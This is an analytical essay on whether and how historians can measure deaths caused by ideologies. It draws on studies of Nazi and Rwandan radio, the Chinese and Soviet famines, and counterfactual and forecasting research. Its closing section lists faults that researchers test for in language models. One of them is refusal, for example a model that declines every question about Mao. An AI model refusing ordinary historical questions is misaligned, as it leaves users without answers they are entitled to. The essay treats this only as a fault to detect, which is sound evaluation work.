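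Functionalists such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen explained the genocide by the way the Nazi government worked. Its policy toward Jews changed repeatedly. Officials first pressed Jews to emigrate, then planned to deport them to a reservation in Poland, and in 1940 considered sending them to Madagascar. Rival agencies competed to offer more radical solutions, and after the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 they had millions more Jews under their control and nowhere to send them. On this account, the genocide grew out of improvised measures, not a plan made in the 1920s.

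The written evidence doesn't fully support either side. *Mein Kampf* is full of hatred of Jews but contains no plan to kill them all. Hitler told the German parliament in January 1939 that a world war would bring the annihilation of the Jews in Europe, yet no one has found a written order from him for the genocide.

Since the 1990s most specialists have combined the two accounts. Christopher Browning dates the main decisions to the summer and autumn of 1941, after the mass shootings of Soviet Jews had begun. Ian Kershaw described officials as "working towards the Führer", meaning that they guessed what Hitler wanted and acted without waiting for orders. Studies based on eastern European archives also found that local officials often pushed for killings themselves, many of them citing shortages of food and housing.

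This explains the timing of the genocide better than a plan from the 1920s does, but it doesn't make ideology less important. A food shortage in an occupied city doesn't determine whom officials starve. German officials chose Jews because they already regarded them as an enemy to get rid of. In Fascist Italy, Mussolini had ruled for sixteen years before his government passed its main antisemitic laws in 1938, and Italy's Jews were deported to death camps only after German troops occupied the country in 1943. Dictatorship, nationalism and war were therefore not enough without a government committed to removing the Jews.

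If the historian Christopher Browning is right, an ideology can cause mass murder through the people who give the orders, even if many of those who carry them out give the ideology little thought. Browning studied a police battalion of about 500 men whose commander, before a massacre of Jews at Józefów in Poland in July 1942, offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward at once. Browning explained the behaviour of the rest mainly by conformity and deference to authority. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, explained it by a hatred of Jews that he thought most Germans shared.

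Some writers trace Nazi mass killing further back, to Darwin. In *From Darwin to Hitler* (2004), the historian Richard Weikart argued that Darwinism weakened the belief that all human lives have equal value, and so gave scientific respectability to eugenics, the killing of disabled people and racial extermination. He didn't claim that Darwinism was enough to produce the Holocaust. Robert Richards, a historian of science, replied in *Was Hitler a Darwinian?* (2013) that Hitler took his racial ideas from writers such as Arthur de Gobineau, whose main work on race appeared before *On the Origin of Species*, and Houston Stewart Chamberlain, who rejected Darwin's theory.

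Weikart can point to Hitler's talk of a struggle for existence and to the teaching of evolution in Nazi schools. But Darwin's readers in other countries behaved very differently. Britain, where Darwin lived and published, never passed a compulsory sterilisation law. The link to eugenics is plausible, but Darwinism explains little about why the Nazis chose to murder Jews.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

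Historians usually have to weigh such evidence by judgement. Economists have tried to measure the effect of propaganda by comparing places that differed only in how much of it reached them.

The best-known attempt concerns Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government in April 1994 and organised the murder of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority in about three months. The radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and urged Hutus to kill them. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) calculated RTLM's reception in 1,065 villages from the positions of its two transmitters and a detailed map of Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals. He compared villages within the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from a transmitter, so that the remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill happened to stand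 in the way. To measure violence, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and 433,000 for other attacks.

Villages with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than villages with none. Militia violence was also higher in villages within ten kilometres of places that could hear the station, perhaps because militiamen who listened then recruited their neighbours. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a less extreme station, made no detectable difference, which suggests that the content mattered rather than radio itself. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM accounted for 10 per cent of those prosecuted, about 51,000 people, and 29 per cent of the militia violence.

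The estimate depends heavily on the effect on neighbouring villages. Of the 22,000 militia prosecutions he attributed to the station, only about 6,000 came from reception in the village itself. Without the effect on neighbours, the total would fall to about 34,000 people, or 7 per cent.

The political scientist Scott Straus was sceptical of large effects before this study appeared. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* draws on a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after someone came to them in person, usually an official or a group of violent men. Straus also found that the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards, when most of the killing was over. Perpetrators may lie about their motives, as he acknowledged, and many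 early broadcasts are missing. Those who said radio had incited them were also more violent and more likely to have led others. This fits the idea that a few listeners recruited many people who had never heard the station.

Even the station's range is uncertain. According to Straus, a technician told the international tribunal that RTLM's transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than its 100-watt transmitter in the capital, but the government data Yanagizawa-Drott used put the Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts.

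Another critic, Danning, objected in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that a village's radio reception does not show whether its people listened. Rwandans often listened in groups, and many worked on high slopes where the signal was better than in their villages. The criticism is fair, but it could mean that the effect was larger than estimated. If people from villages without reception heard the broadcasts elsewhere, the difference in violence between those villages and villages with reception would be smaller than if they had heard nothing.

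Danning also tested how well the statistical model predicted violence with and without radio reception. He reports in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, written for the American free-speech organisation FIRE, that the difference was tiny. This is evidence against the popular belief that radio was the main cause. It is weaker evidence against an effect of 10 per cent, because a modest cause can change the death toll by thousands while barely improving the forecast for any one village.

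Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) offer a more direct challenge in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, using new and, they argue, more accurate data on both coverage and participation. They found that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas that RTLM reached, but that coverage had no significant link to how many people took part. The station probably helped the killing start sooner in some places, but it is now in doubt whether it also drew in tens of thousands of extra killers.

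### Radio and the Nazi vote

German radio offers a better test in one respect, because its political content changed twice while the transmitters were in use. Until 1929 it carried almost no politics. The government then introduced pro-government news and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared election results in places with stronger and weaker signals through all three periods.

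They found that radio reduced the Nazi vote while the party's opponents controlled it and increased the vote afterwards. They estimated that without radio the party would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930, instead of about 18.2 per cent, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933, instead of 43.9 per cent. The reversal makes it hard to argue that places with good reception simply had voters who liked or disliked the Nazis for other reasons.

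Radio was nevertheless a small part of the party's rise. The Nazi vote grew from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, while radio broadcasts were either non-political or hostile to the party. Between November 1932 and March 1933 it rose by 10.8 percentage points, and radio accounts for about a quarter of that. By then the government was also arresting communist leaders, and Nazis were attacking Social Democratic meetings.

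After 1933, areas with better radio reception sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and more Jews were among the early deportees, many of them after neighbours had denounced them. The propaganda worked best where antisemitism was already strong, for instance in towns whose inhabitants had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. It reduced both letters and deportations in places with a history of little antisemitism. Historians who cite older hatreds as an alternative explanation to Nazi ideology may therefore be separating two causes that worked together.

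### Promotions and quotas in the Great Leap famine

Research on China's famine has concentrated on officials. Some provinces suffered far more than others, although the same party governed them all. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen looked for the reason in the careers of provincial leaders. They compared full members of the party's Central Committee with alternates, who ranked lower and had no vote. Alternates had more to gain from a promotion, so they had more reason to impress Beijing by collecting grain.

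Provinces under alternates handed over about 3 percentage points more of their grain and had about 1.1 more excess deaths per 1,000 people. Kung and Chen calculated that rank alone explained about 17 per cent of the excess death rate. They presented this as an alternative to the view that ideology explained the officials' zeal.

Ranks weren't assigned at random, however, so alternates may have differed from full members in other ways. Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao questioned the career explanation in a 2014 article and emphasized political loyalty instead. Even if Kung and Chen are right about the provinces, ambition doesn't replace ideology as an explanation for the whole famine. Collecting too much grain helped an official's career only because Mao's government wanted grain and trusted reports of miraculous harvests. The government may have set the targets for ideological reasons, and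 officials may then have exceeded them to advance their careers.

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Meng, Qian and Yared tried to explain why death rates during the famine were higher in rural areas that produced more food per person. They blamed a rule that set each area's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive areas.

An invented example shows how such a rule can cause the worst hunger in the most productive districts. Suppose the government expects one district to grow 300 kilograms of grain per person and another to grow 200, and wants to leave 150 in each, so it sets quotas of 150 and 50. Both harvests then come in 20 per cent smaller than expected. The richer district grows 240 kilograms, hands over 150 and keeps 90. The poorer one grows 160, hands over 50 and keeps 110.

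Meng and colleagues estimated that this inflexible system accounted for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. Nothing in Marx requires fixed quotas, but a government that has abolished the grain market needs another way to move food, and it needs honest information to do that well.

### Why so many Ukrainians died in 1933

Ukrainians were about a fifth of the Soviet population but about two fifths of those who died in the famine of 1932–33. Some historians believe that Stalin's government targeted them, while others think so many died because they lived in grain-growing regions where the harvest failed and officials took the most grain.

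Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, tested these explanations with archival data for 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. They first asked whether there was enough food. Rural Ukrainians needed 0.78 kilograms of grain per person a day. The 1932 harvest would have given them 1.01 kilograms if the government had taken nothing from the countryside, but after it took its share they had about 0.5. The other republics also grew enough to feed themselves without Ukraine's grain.

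They then compared provinces with similar expected harvests and similar shares of people living in towns. An entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in 1933 than one with no Ukrainians, while the size of the harvest made no clear difference. The same pattern held for Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus but not for other minorities, and it did not appear in the 1892 famine under the tsars. The government had also taken a larger share of the harvest from provinces with more Ukrainians.

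If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as their neighbours, the famine's toll would have been 92 per cent lower in Ukraine and 77 per cent lower in the three republics together. Biased grain collection explains about half of this difference. The percentages refer to the deaths predicted by the statistical model, which total 1.5 million for Ukraine. Demographers cited by Markevich and colleagues estimate that 2.6 to 3.9 million people died in Ukraine, so applying the 92 per cent to those totals would require further evidence.

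The historian Mark Tauger, who stresses crop failure, criticised an earlier draft by Naumenko and her co-authors in *The Environmental Economy of the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*. He accused them of leaving out evidence about the agricultural disasters of 1931–32 and of being inconsistent about whether the government meant to starve Ukrainians. The harvest did collapse, and the government took less grain, 4.2 million tons in 1932 compared with 7.3 million the year before. But by Markevich and colleagues' figures, the harvest fell from 16.8 to 9.1 million tons, so the share taken rose slightly, from 43 to 46 per cent.

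Naumenko points out in *Stalin's Famine* that the harvest of 1936 was about as small as that of 1932, yet no mass starvation followed. By then the government had made its quotas more predictable and let peasants keep their own gardens and animals. The doctrine and the ruler were the same in both years, so these policy changes probably saved many lives. They didn't prevent famine from returning in 1946–47, after the war.

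Naumenko is more cautious about intent than many who cite her work. She argues that policy caused the famine, but that this doesn't show anyone planned it. The statistics don't show whether the bias came from Stalin, the rest of the leadership or local officials, and no one has found a document in which Stalin ordered the starvation of Ukrainians as such. *Debating famine and genocide* likewise treats grain as the government's main aim, and suggests that historians think of the famine as an imperial assault by the centre on its peripheries.

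The result partly supports and partly weakens the case for blaming communism. Forced collectivisation came out of the party's programme, but discrimination against Ukrainians contradicted the Bolshevik doctrine that all ethnic groups were equal. Anyone who attributes every one of these deaths to Marxism therefore has to explain a bias that Marxism condemned, while anyone who blames only Russian imperialism has to explain why the famine came with collectivisation, and why millions of people starved under collectivised farming in China with little difference between ethnic groups.

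### What the Russian Revolution did for Marx

Influence can also run from governments to ideas. In *The Mainstreaming of Marx* (2023), Phillip Magness and Michael Makovi asked how famous Marx would have become without the Russian Revolution. They counted how often his name appears in Google's collection of scanned books and compared his mentions with those of a weighted mix of other authors whose mentions had followed a similar course before 1917. After 1917, mentions of Marx rose far above the mix, and Magness and Makovi concluded that he owes much of his later standing to the revolution.

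Their method can't separate the revolution's effect from that of anything else that raised interest in Marx, but not in the other authors, at about the same time. Mentions are also a poor measure of influence, because a book that attacks Marx counts as much as one that follows him. And the result doesn't show that Marx had little effect on the revolution itself, whose leaders had read him for decades.

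Copying between governments affects comparisons between countries. Mao's party, founded in 1921 with help from Moscow, took its model of government and farming largely from the Soviet Union. When communist governments in several countries collectivise farms and people starve, the cases are not necessarily independent tests of Marx's ideas, because some may show the effects of copying Stalin.

### Why local effects don't add up to an ideology's total

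A result such as "10 per cent of the violence" can't be used to calculate how many deaths an ideology caused, because the studies compare places within one country and so measure only what differed between them.

| Study | What differed between places | What the places shared |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in Rwanda | whether a hill blocked the signal | civil war, militias, a government bent on genocide |
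| Radio in Germany | strength of the signal | economic depression, Nazi rallies and newspapers |
| Careers in China | rank of the provincial leader | communist rule, communes, Mao's targets |
| Quotas in China | productivity of the land | communist rule, communes, no free grain market |
| Famine in the Soviet Union | share of Ukrainians | collectivisation, Stalin, a ban on trading food |

Suppose that two Chinese provinces have excess death rates of 20 and 21 per 1,000, and that the difference is due to the rank of their leaders. Comparing the provinces can show that rank accounts for 1 death per 1,000, but not how many of the other 20 communism caused, if any, because both provinces were communist. Similarly, Hutus in Rwandan villages that could not receive the radio station RTLM also killed their neighbours, often after hearing the same ideas from officials and militiamen. The station's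 effect may therefore be far smaller than that of the ideology it broadcast.

Silencing a station everywhere is also different from blocking its signal in one village. Yanagizawa-Drott notes that his estimate of a genocide without RTLM ignores how politicians would have responded. Silencing the station would have saved fewer people than he estimated if they had moved the same messages to Radio Rwanda or sent more organisers into the countryside, and more if the militias had failed to coordinate at all.

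The effects of broadcasts also depend on the circumstances. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, written about an early version of the Rwandan study, points out that a local estimate can't disprove Straus's claim that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. In a country at peace, with police who arrested murderers, the same broadcasts might have led to few deaths. The German broadcasts had opposite effects in different towns, so researchers can't calculate a total by multiplying the number of broadcasts by a fixed number of deaths.

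The percentages from different studies also cannot simply be added. Kung and Chen's 17 per cent and Meng and colleagues' 32 to 43 per cent both concern grain that the government took from villages, so they probably include some of the same deaths. In the Soviet case, bias against Ukrainians may account for 77 per cent of the deaths while collectivisation was necessary for nearly all of them. Both claims can be true although they add up to more than 100 per cent, as in the invented famine with two causes.

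Studies that compare countries examine the role of ideology more directly. In a 2003 study, the political scientist Barbara Harff examined 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. Such killing was about two and a half times as likely where the rulers held an ideology that justified persecuting or eliminating a group. Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago found in 2010 that autocracies, especially communist ones, were more prone to mass killing in general. They found no statistically significant link for the narrower category of genocide and political mass murder.

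These studies cover few cases, and many of the governments learned from one another. Rulers may also adopt a murderous ideology because they already plan to attack a group, which would produce the same pattern even if the ideology had no effect. Harff's result is still a good reason to worry when a government at war declares part of its population an enemy. But the two-and-a-half-fold increase is in how often mass killing begins, and it doesn't predict how many people will be killed.

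## What can be known about how history would have gone otherwise

The but-for test depends on whether Russia would have had a famine in 1932 without the Bolsheviks, and nobody can observe a Russia without them. Mass killing may be more common under governments with murderous ideologies, but that doesn't settle what would have happened in this case.

Historians can't observe how events would have gone otherwise, and doctors have the same problem with individual patients. Suppose that in a drug trial, 20 of 100 untreated patients die, but only 10 of 100 treated patients do. The trial shows that the drug saves about one patient in ten. It can't show which of the 90 treated survivors would have died without the drug, because nobody saw what would have happened to them without it. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) notes that statisticians can never observe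 the same case under identical conditions both with and without a cause. It quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who wrote that a counterfactual "can never be subjected to any direct empirical test".

Indirect evidence can still count for or against a counterfactual claim. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Former Kennedy administration officials maintained that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had stood firmer in earlier confrontations. Soviet evidence that came to light in the Gorbachev era suggests instead that Khrushchev overestimated Kennedy's resolve, expected him to invade Cuba, and sent the missiles secretly because he feared that the American navy would stop them. This evidence about what Khrushchev believed makes the officials' claim about what he would have done much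 less likely.

### Criteria for a good counterfactual

In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a letter to Mao during a party meeting at Lushan. Mao had lowered some of his targets that spring, but he took the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng and started a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts. By the official death rates, nearly two thirds of the famine's excess deaths came in 1960. A historian might therefore claim that if Mao had accepted the criticism, far fewer people would have died that year.

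The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such claims in their 1996 book *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*:

- clarity: the historian states exactly what changes and what follows from it
- logical consistency: the assumptions don't contradict each other or the change itself
- historical consistency: the change alters as few established facts as possible (the "minimal-rewrite rule")
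- theoretical consistency: the steps from the change to the outcome fit well-established theories
- statistical consistency: the steps also fit well-established statistical patterns
- projectability: the principles behind the steps have implications that someone can test on other cases

The claim about Lushan does fairly well. It changes only Mao's reaction to one letter, and his retreat in the spring makes a milder reaction believable. It can also be tested, because if the campaign against doubters prolonged the famine, provinces where officials pursued it harder should have lost more people than otherwise similar provinces. The claim is weaker on timing, because farmers had already sown less grain for 1959, and the government would still have had to take less of it that autumn.

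People often break the rule of logical consistency without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, partly because Americans would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars would also have built railways. Germany's Social Democrats took their programme from Marx, so it would be the same mistake to argue that without him Russia would have become a peaceful democracy in which workers voted for a similar party.

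The minimal-rewrite rule is harder to apply to claims about ideologies. Levy considers close elections, assassinations, battles and changes in the wind good starting points, because any of them could easily have gone the other way while everything else stayed the same. Changes to a political system or a culture rarely qualify. His example is the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have avoided the Cold War. Whatever made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the effect of democracy alone. Drèze and Sen's claim that a free press would have forced China's government to act against the famine has the same difficulty, because a China with free newspapers in 1959 would have had a very different government. Their claim has to rest on comparisons with countries such as India.

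A counterfactual that breaks the minimal-rewrite rule may still be true. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that if an outcome would have been different without some condition, then that condition helps to explain the outcome, however far-fetched its absence may be. In his view, the rule is useful mainly because small changes are easier to evaluate. This limit on what historians can find out biases their conclusions. Removing Mao's temper at Lushan is a small enough change to satisfy the rule, but removing communist doctrine is not, so a historian who follows the rule will keep finding that leaders mattered and will rarely be able to find that a doctrine did.

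Lebow also doubts the criteria that appeal to established theories, because he thinks political science has no generally accepted theories. Levy keeps a looser version, in which documents and case studies can stand in for statistical laws. Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less worried, and recommends mapping the possible histories that each theory allows instead of looking for a single answer. This would show readers which conclusions depend on the choice of theory, but not which theory is right.

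### How specialists treat unwelcome what-ifs

Anyone who judges what could have happened already knows what did, and this knowledge distorts the judgement. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. Afterwards, when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they really had. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A reader who knows that Soviet collectivisation ended in famine may think the *Communist Manifesto* made the famine inevitable, and one who knows how many Indians starved under British rule may think the first trading posts made those deaths inevitable.

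Specialists can also resist counterfactuals that conflict with their theories. In a study published in 1998, Tetlock asked 94 specialists in world politics about close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that a small change would have made history go very differently. Those who believed that the Soviet Union had a fixed character rejected scenarios in which new leaders avoided the Cold War. The specialists' beliefs and cognitive style, in particular how much they wanted simple and settled explanations, accounted for 34 to 48 per cent of the variance in how strongly they resisted unwelcome scenarios.

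Tetlock described three defences. Suppose Ruth, who thinks collective farming leads to famine, hears the claim about Lushan. She can deny that Mao could have reacted differently. She can accept that he could have, but deny that it would have saved many lives. Or she can accept both points and reply that the party would soon have launched another Great Leap, so history would have returned to its course. Tetlock's specialists used the third defence most often and the first least often.

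Peter has the same options. If he thinks colonial rule made mass starvation in India inevitable, he won't like the suggestion that a more generous viceroy could have saved millions in 1877. Yet three years earlier, the British had imported rice into Bihar during a drought, and very few people there starved. He could reply that London would never have paid for such imports again.

Even if an event had gone differently, history would sometimes have returned to its course. After Vietnamese communists attacked an American base at Pleiku in 1965, the United States escalated the war. But McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. Levy thinks that anyone who proposes a counterfactual should check whether later events would have led to the same outcome. Lebow cites two historians who argue that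 the Spanish Armada could easily have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England, but that the overstretched Spanish empire would have lost it again fairly soon.

Ruth should say what would have brought the famine back and roughly when, because without a date the defence becomes an excuse. She should then look for evidence, and she would find some on both sides. Mao launched another violent campaign, the Cultural Revolution, in 1966. But the party never repeated the Great Leap, even though it kept the communes for another twenty years.

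Someone with good evidence for a theory should doubt what-if scenarios that contradict it, so resistance to them isn't always bias. The influence of cognitive style is harder to justify, because a preference for simple explanations is not evidence about the Soviet Union. Tetlock also found that specialists whose forecasts had failed readily accepted close calls that helped their case, arguing, for instance, that the event they had predicted almost happened. People apply a double standard if they accept that history could easily have gone differently only when the actual outcome contradicts their theory.

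Tetlock asked about leaders, wars and crises, not how many people an ideology had killed, so his percentages don't measure bias in specialists' estimates of death tolls.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Imagining other outcomes in detail is a well-known remedy for hindsight bias. In an experiment Lebow describes, he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. One group got only the question, a second also got three moments when events could have gone differently, and a third got those moments plus arguments for why each alternative was plausible. The more help the experts had in imagining alternatives, the less inevitable the real outcome seemed.

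But this remedy can also make people see too many possibilities. Tetlock and Lebow published a fuller set of experiments in 2001, covering the missile crisis and the West's rise to world dominance. They asked experts when some peaceful ending to the crisis became inevitable, and when all more violent endings became impossible. Both questions must have the same correct answer, because peace is certain exactly when violence is impossible. Yet experts thought events had been more open when the question was about violence.

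The experts' probabilities were also inconsistent. Tetlock and Lebow asked one group for the probability that the missile crisis would end in peace and another for the probability that it would end in war. The two added up to 1.19, although they should have added up to 1 because the crisis had to end in one or the other. When Tetlock and Lebow split the alternatives into parts and asked about each part separately, the total rose to 1.38 among open-minded experts judging the missile crisis and to 1.41 among those judging the rise of the West.

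In an invented example, an expert puts the chance of war in October 1962 at 30 per cent. Asked separately about each kind of war, he gives 20 per cent to a war confined to the Caribbean, 15 per cent to a wider war without nuclear weapons and 10 per cent to a nuclear war. These cover the same possibilities but add up to 45 per cent, because each one became easier to believe when he pictured it. Even fiction can have this effect. Lebow cites an experiment in which people who read invented stories about what patients did after therapy rated those outcomes as more likely than other people did, even when they knew the stories were hypothetical.

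Splitting the alternatives weakened the link between what experts believed about politics in general and how they judged the particular case. The correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.27 for the missile crisis, and from 0.63 to 0.25 for the rise of the West. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so general beliefs accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the differences between experts' judgments before the split and about 7 per cent after it.

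Experts therefore face a trade-off between rigidity and incoherence. If they rely on a theory, they may dismiss real alternatives, as when an expert on Stalinism explains everything by Leninist doctrine. If they picture one alternative after another, they may end up believing in more of them than can be true together, as when an expert sees a democratic Russia as the likely alternative at every turning point.

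If experts put the chance of peace at 65 per cent and the chance of war at 54, the figures add up to 119 per cent. Dividing both by 1.19 brings the total to 100, with peace at about 55 and war at about 45, but it doesn't show which of the original figures was wrong. If the figure for peace was right, the chance of war was 35 per cent, and if the figure for war was right, it was 54, so it is more honest to report that range. Researchers can look for the same kind of contradiction in the answers of language models, since finding it requires no knowledge of what would have happened.

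### How far from the turning point anyone can see

Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2015), thinks some counterfactuals are "pretty easy and clear". If nobody had murdered Julius Caesar in 44 BC, he would very probably have led Rome for another five to ten years. Caplan has no idea whether the empire would have lasted longer, and he makes no confident claims about a world without Christianity. He thinks a useful counterfactual should reverse a rare but powerful event, extrapolate from long-run trends, and stop after a decade or two.

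Caplan was answering the objection that Tetlock had shown political experts to be bad at prediction. He replied that Tetlock deliberately left out easy questions, and that simply projecting existing patterns forward often works well. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the popular claim that Tetlock's earlier project showed experts to be no better than "dart-tossing chimps". They write that it showed that accuracy fell as events became more distant, and that how fast it fell depended on the region, the period and the subject.

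Researchers in the newer study scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. The samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think. Forecasts also aren't counterfactuals, but both require reasoning forward from known conditions, and researchers can eventually check forecasts.

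This evidence supports Caplan's preference for short horizons, but a short horizon isn't always enough. He says, for example, that Europe would very likely have stayed at peace for at least a few more years if Gavrilo Princip had not shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Lebow agrees that the war depended on the assassination, which nearly failed. According to Levy, the historian Paul Schroeder disagrees because he thinks too many things would have had to change to avoid the war. The Balkan crises of the preceding years support both views, because they show that dangerous incidents were common but that Europe could survive them without a general war.

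The passing of time makes Caplan's claim weaker even if he is right about 1914. Suppose the chance of another crisis that leads to a general war is 5 per cent a year, and the years are independent. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for adding up such risks:

chance of at least one event in T years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^T

The chance of a general war is 5 per cent within one year, 23 per cent within five and 64 per cent within twenty. If these numbers are right, war is unlikely by 1919 but more likely than not by 1934.

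A story about how history would have gone otherwise also becomes less likely with each step it adds. Lebow invents the claim that there would have been no world war and no Holocaust if Mozart had lived to 65, because his later music would have weakened romanticism and with it nationalism. If such a story has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance, the whole story has about a 3 per cent chance. With eight steps, the chance is less than half a per cent. The real course of history was also one of a great many possible paths and would have looked just as unlikely in advance, so the low odds of an alternative don't show that what happened was inevitable.

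It is usually easier to know what would not have happened than what would have happened instead. Caplan's claim that North Korea would not be a communist dictatorship without Princip's shots doesn't require him to know how Korea would have developed, since almost any large change to twentieth-century history could have prevented that particular state from forming. Claims about lives lost are harder to establish, because to calculate how many more people would have survived without a particular government, a historian has to subtract the deaths under whatever would have replaced it.

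The political scientist Ian Lustick thinks computer simulation could help. A researcher can build an artificial world of states or parties, run it thousands of times with small changes, and count how often each outcome occurs. The shares always add up to 1, and attachment to a theory or the vividness of a story doesn't affect the count. Tetlock thought simulation was promising in principle but unlikely to persuade people or to work in practice. Lustick thinks Tetlock's pessimism is mistaken.

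Simulations have exposed hidden problems in theories. Lebow cites Lars-Erik Cederman, who tested the theory that states band together against any state that grows too strong. The theory implies that one state should rarely come to dominate all the others, but in Cederman's simulations one regularly did. But a simulation can't provide missing facts about history. To simulate Russia without the Bolsheviks, a programmer would have to decide how likely another government was to seize the peasants' grain. That is much of what historians disagree about, and the computer would only work out the consequences of the programmer's answer.

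### No Lenin, no Bolshevik state, no Marx

Claims about how many deaths communism caused often depend on one of three counterfactuals, which have very different horizons.

| Claim | Time from the change to the outcome | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Without Lenin, the Bolsheviks would not have seized power in 1917 | months | fairly strong |
| Without a Bolshevik state, far fewer people in its territory would have died in the 1930s | 10 to 20 years | moderate |
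| Without Marx, far fewer people would have died under twentieth-century governments | 50 to 150 years | too little to judge either way |

The claim about Lenin depends on changing less than a year of one man's life. When Lenin returned from exile in April 1917, many leading Bolsheviks in Petrograd were willing to tolerate the new provisional government, and he persuaded the party not to. In October he pressed the party's Central Committee to vote for an uprising, over the objections of two of its best-known members. Leon Trotsky, who organised the uprising, later wrote in his diary that it would have happened if he had been absent, but not if he and Lenin had both been absent. Caplan says on Econlib that in decades of reading about the period, he has never come across another party that seriously considered such a coup.

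The best argument against the claim is that some kind of socialist government might have taken power anyway. The provisional government was already very weak, and by September the Bolsheviks had won majorities in the workers' councils of Petrograd and Moscow. But a coalition of socialist parties would not have been the one-party state that Lenin built. Caplan's further claim, that the Nazis probably wouldn't have taken over Germany either, is much less secure because it covers another sixteen years, in which Germany also lost a war and went through a harsh peace and an economic depression.

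The Bolsheviks could have lost power in the civil war. In October 1919 an anti-communist army came within about 400 kilometres of Moscow. The main rival parties had no plan to force peasants onto collective farms, and Markevich and colleagues' figures suggest that the harvest of 1932 could have fed the countryside if the government had taken less of it. Without a Bolshevik state, therefore, the famine of 1932–33 as it happened would almost certainly not have occurred.

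The alternative to Bolshevik rule is much less certain. The generals who fought the Bolsheviks commanded troops who massacred Jews, and their victory could have led to a military dictatorship, more civil war or the break-up of the country. Broadly counted, the Soviet death toll for 1921–1953 was about 14 million. Bolshevik rule added 10 million deaths if the alternative governments would have been responsible for 4 million, but only 2 million if they would have been responsible for 12 million. The 2 million estimate looks unlikely for the 1930s, because Russia would have needed a different disaster on the scale of collectivisation. For the years after 1939, nobody has a good basis for choosing between such figures, since a Europe without the Soviet Union might have had a different world war or none.

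A counterfactual can be unknowable even if it requires only a small change to history. Marx could easily have died of an illness before he and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, but nobody can know how his death would have affected the Russian Revolution 69 years later or the Great Leap Forward 110 years later. Russia also had revolutionaries who owed little to Marx, such as People's Will, the group that killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881. Without Marx, such groups might have led a bloodier revolution or failed completely. Western Europe might have had no mass socialist parties, or milder ones, and nobody knows how that would have affected wages, voting rights or the appeal of fascism.

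The evidence therefore can't show whether a world without Marx would have had more or fewer violent deaths, let alone how many. It can show even less about a world without Adam Smith, the Scottish economist whose *Wealth of Nations* (1776) made the classic case for free markets.

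## How language models answer questions about contested history

Nobody can mark a claim about a world without Marx as right or wrong, whether a historian or a language model makes it. But researchers can check many other answers about contested history, and their tests look for four different faults:

- a wrong fact, such as a death toll that no good source supports
- a tilt in causal judgement, when a model's mistakes about what caused what favour one political side
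- dependence on language or framing, when the same question gets different answers in Turkish and Kurdish, or after the user hints at the answer they want
- refusal, when the model gives no answer or changes the subject

A model can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a model that refuses every question about Mao won't get a date wrong, and a model that gives the same death toll in every language may still be giving the wrong one.

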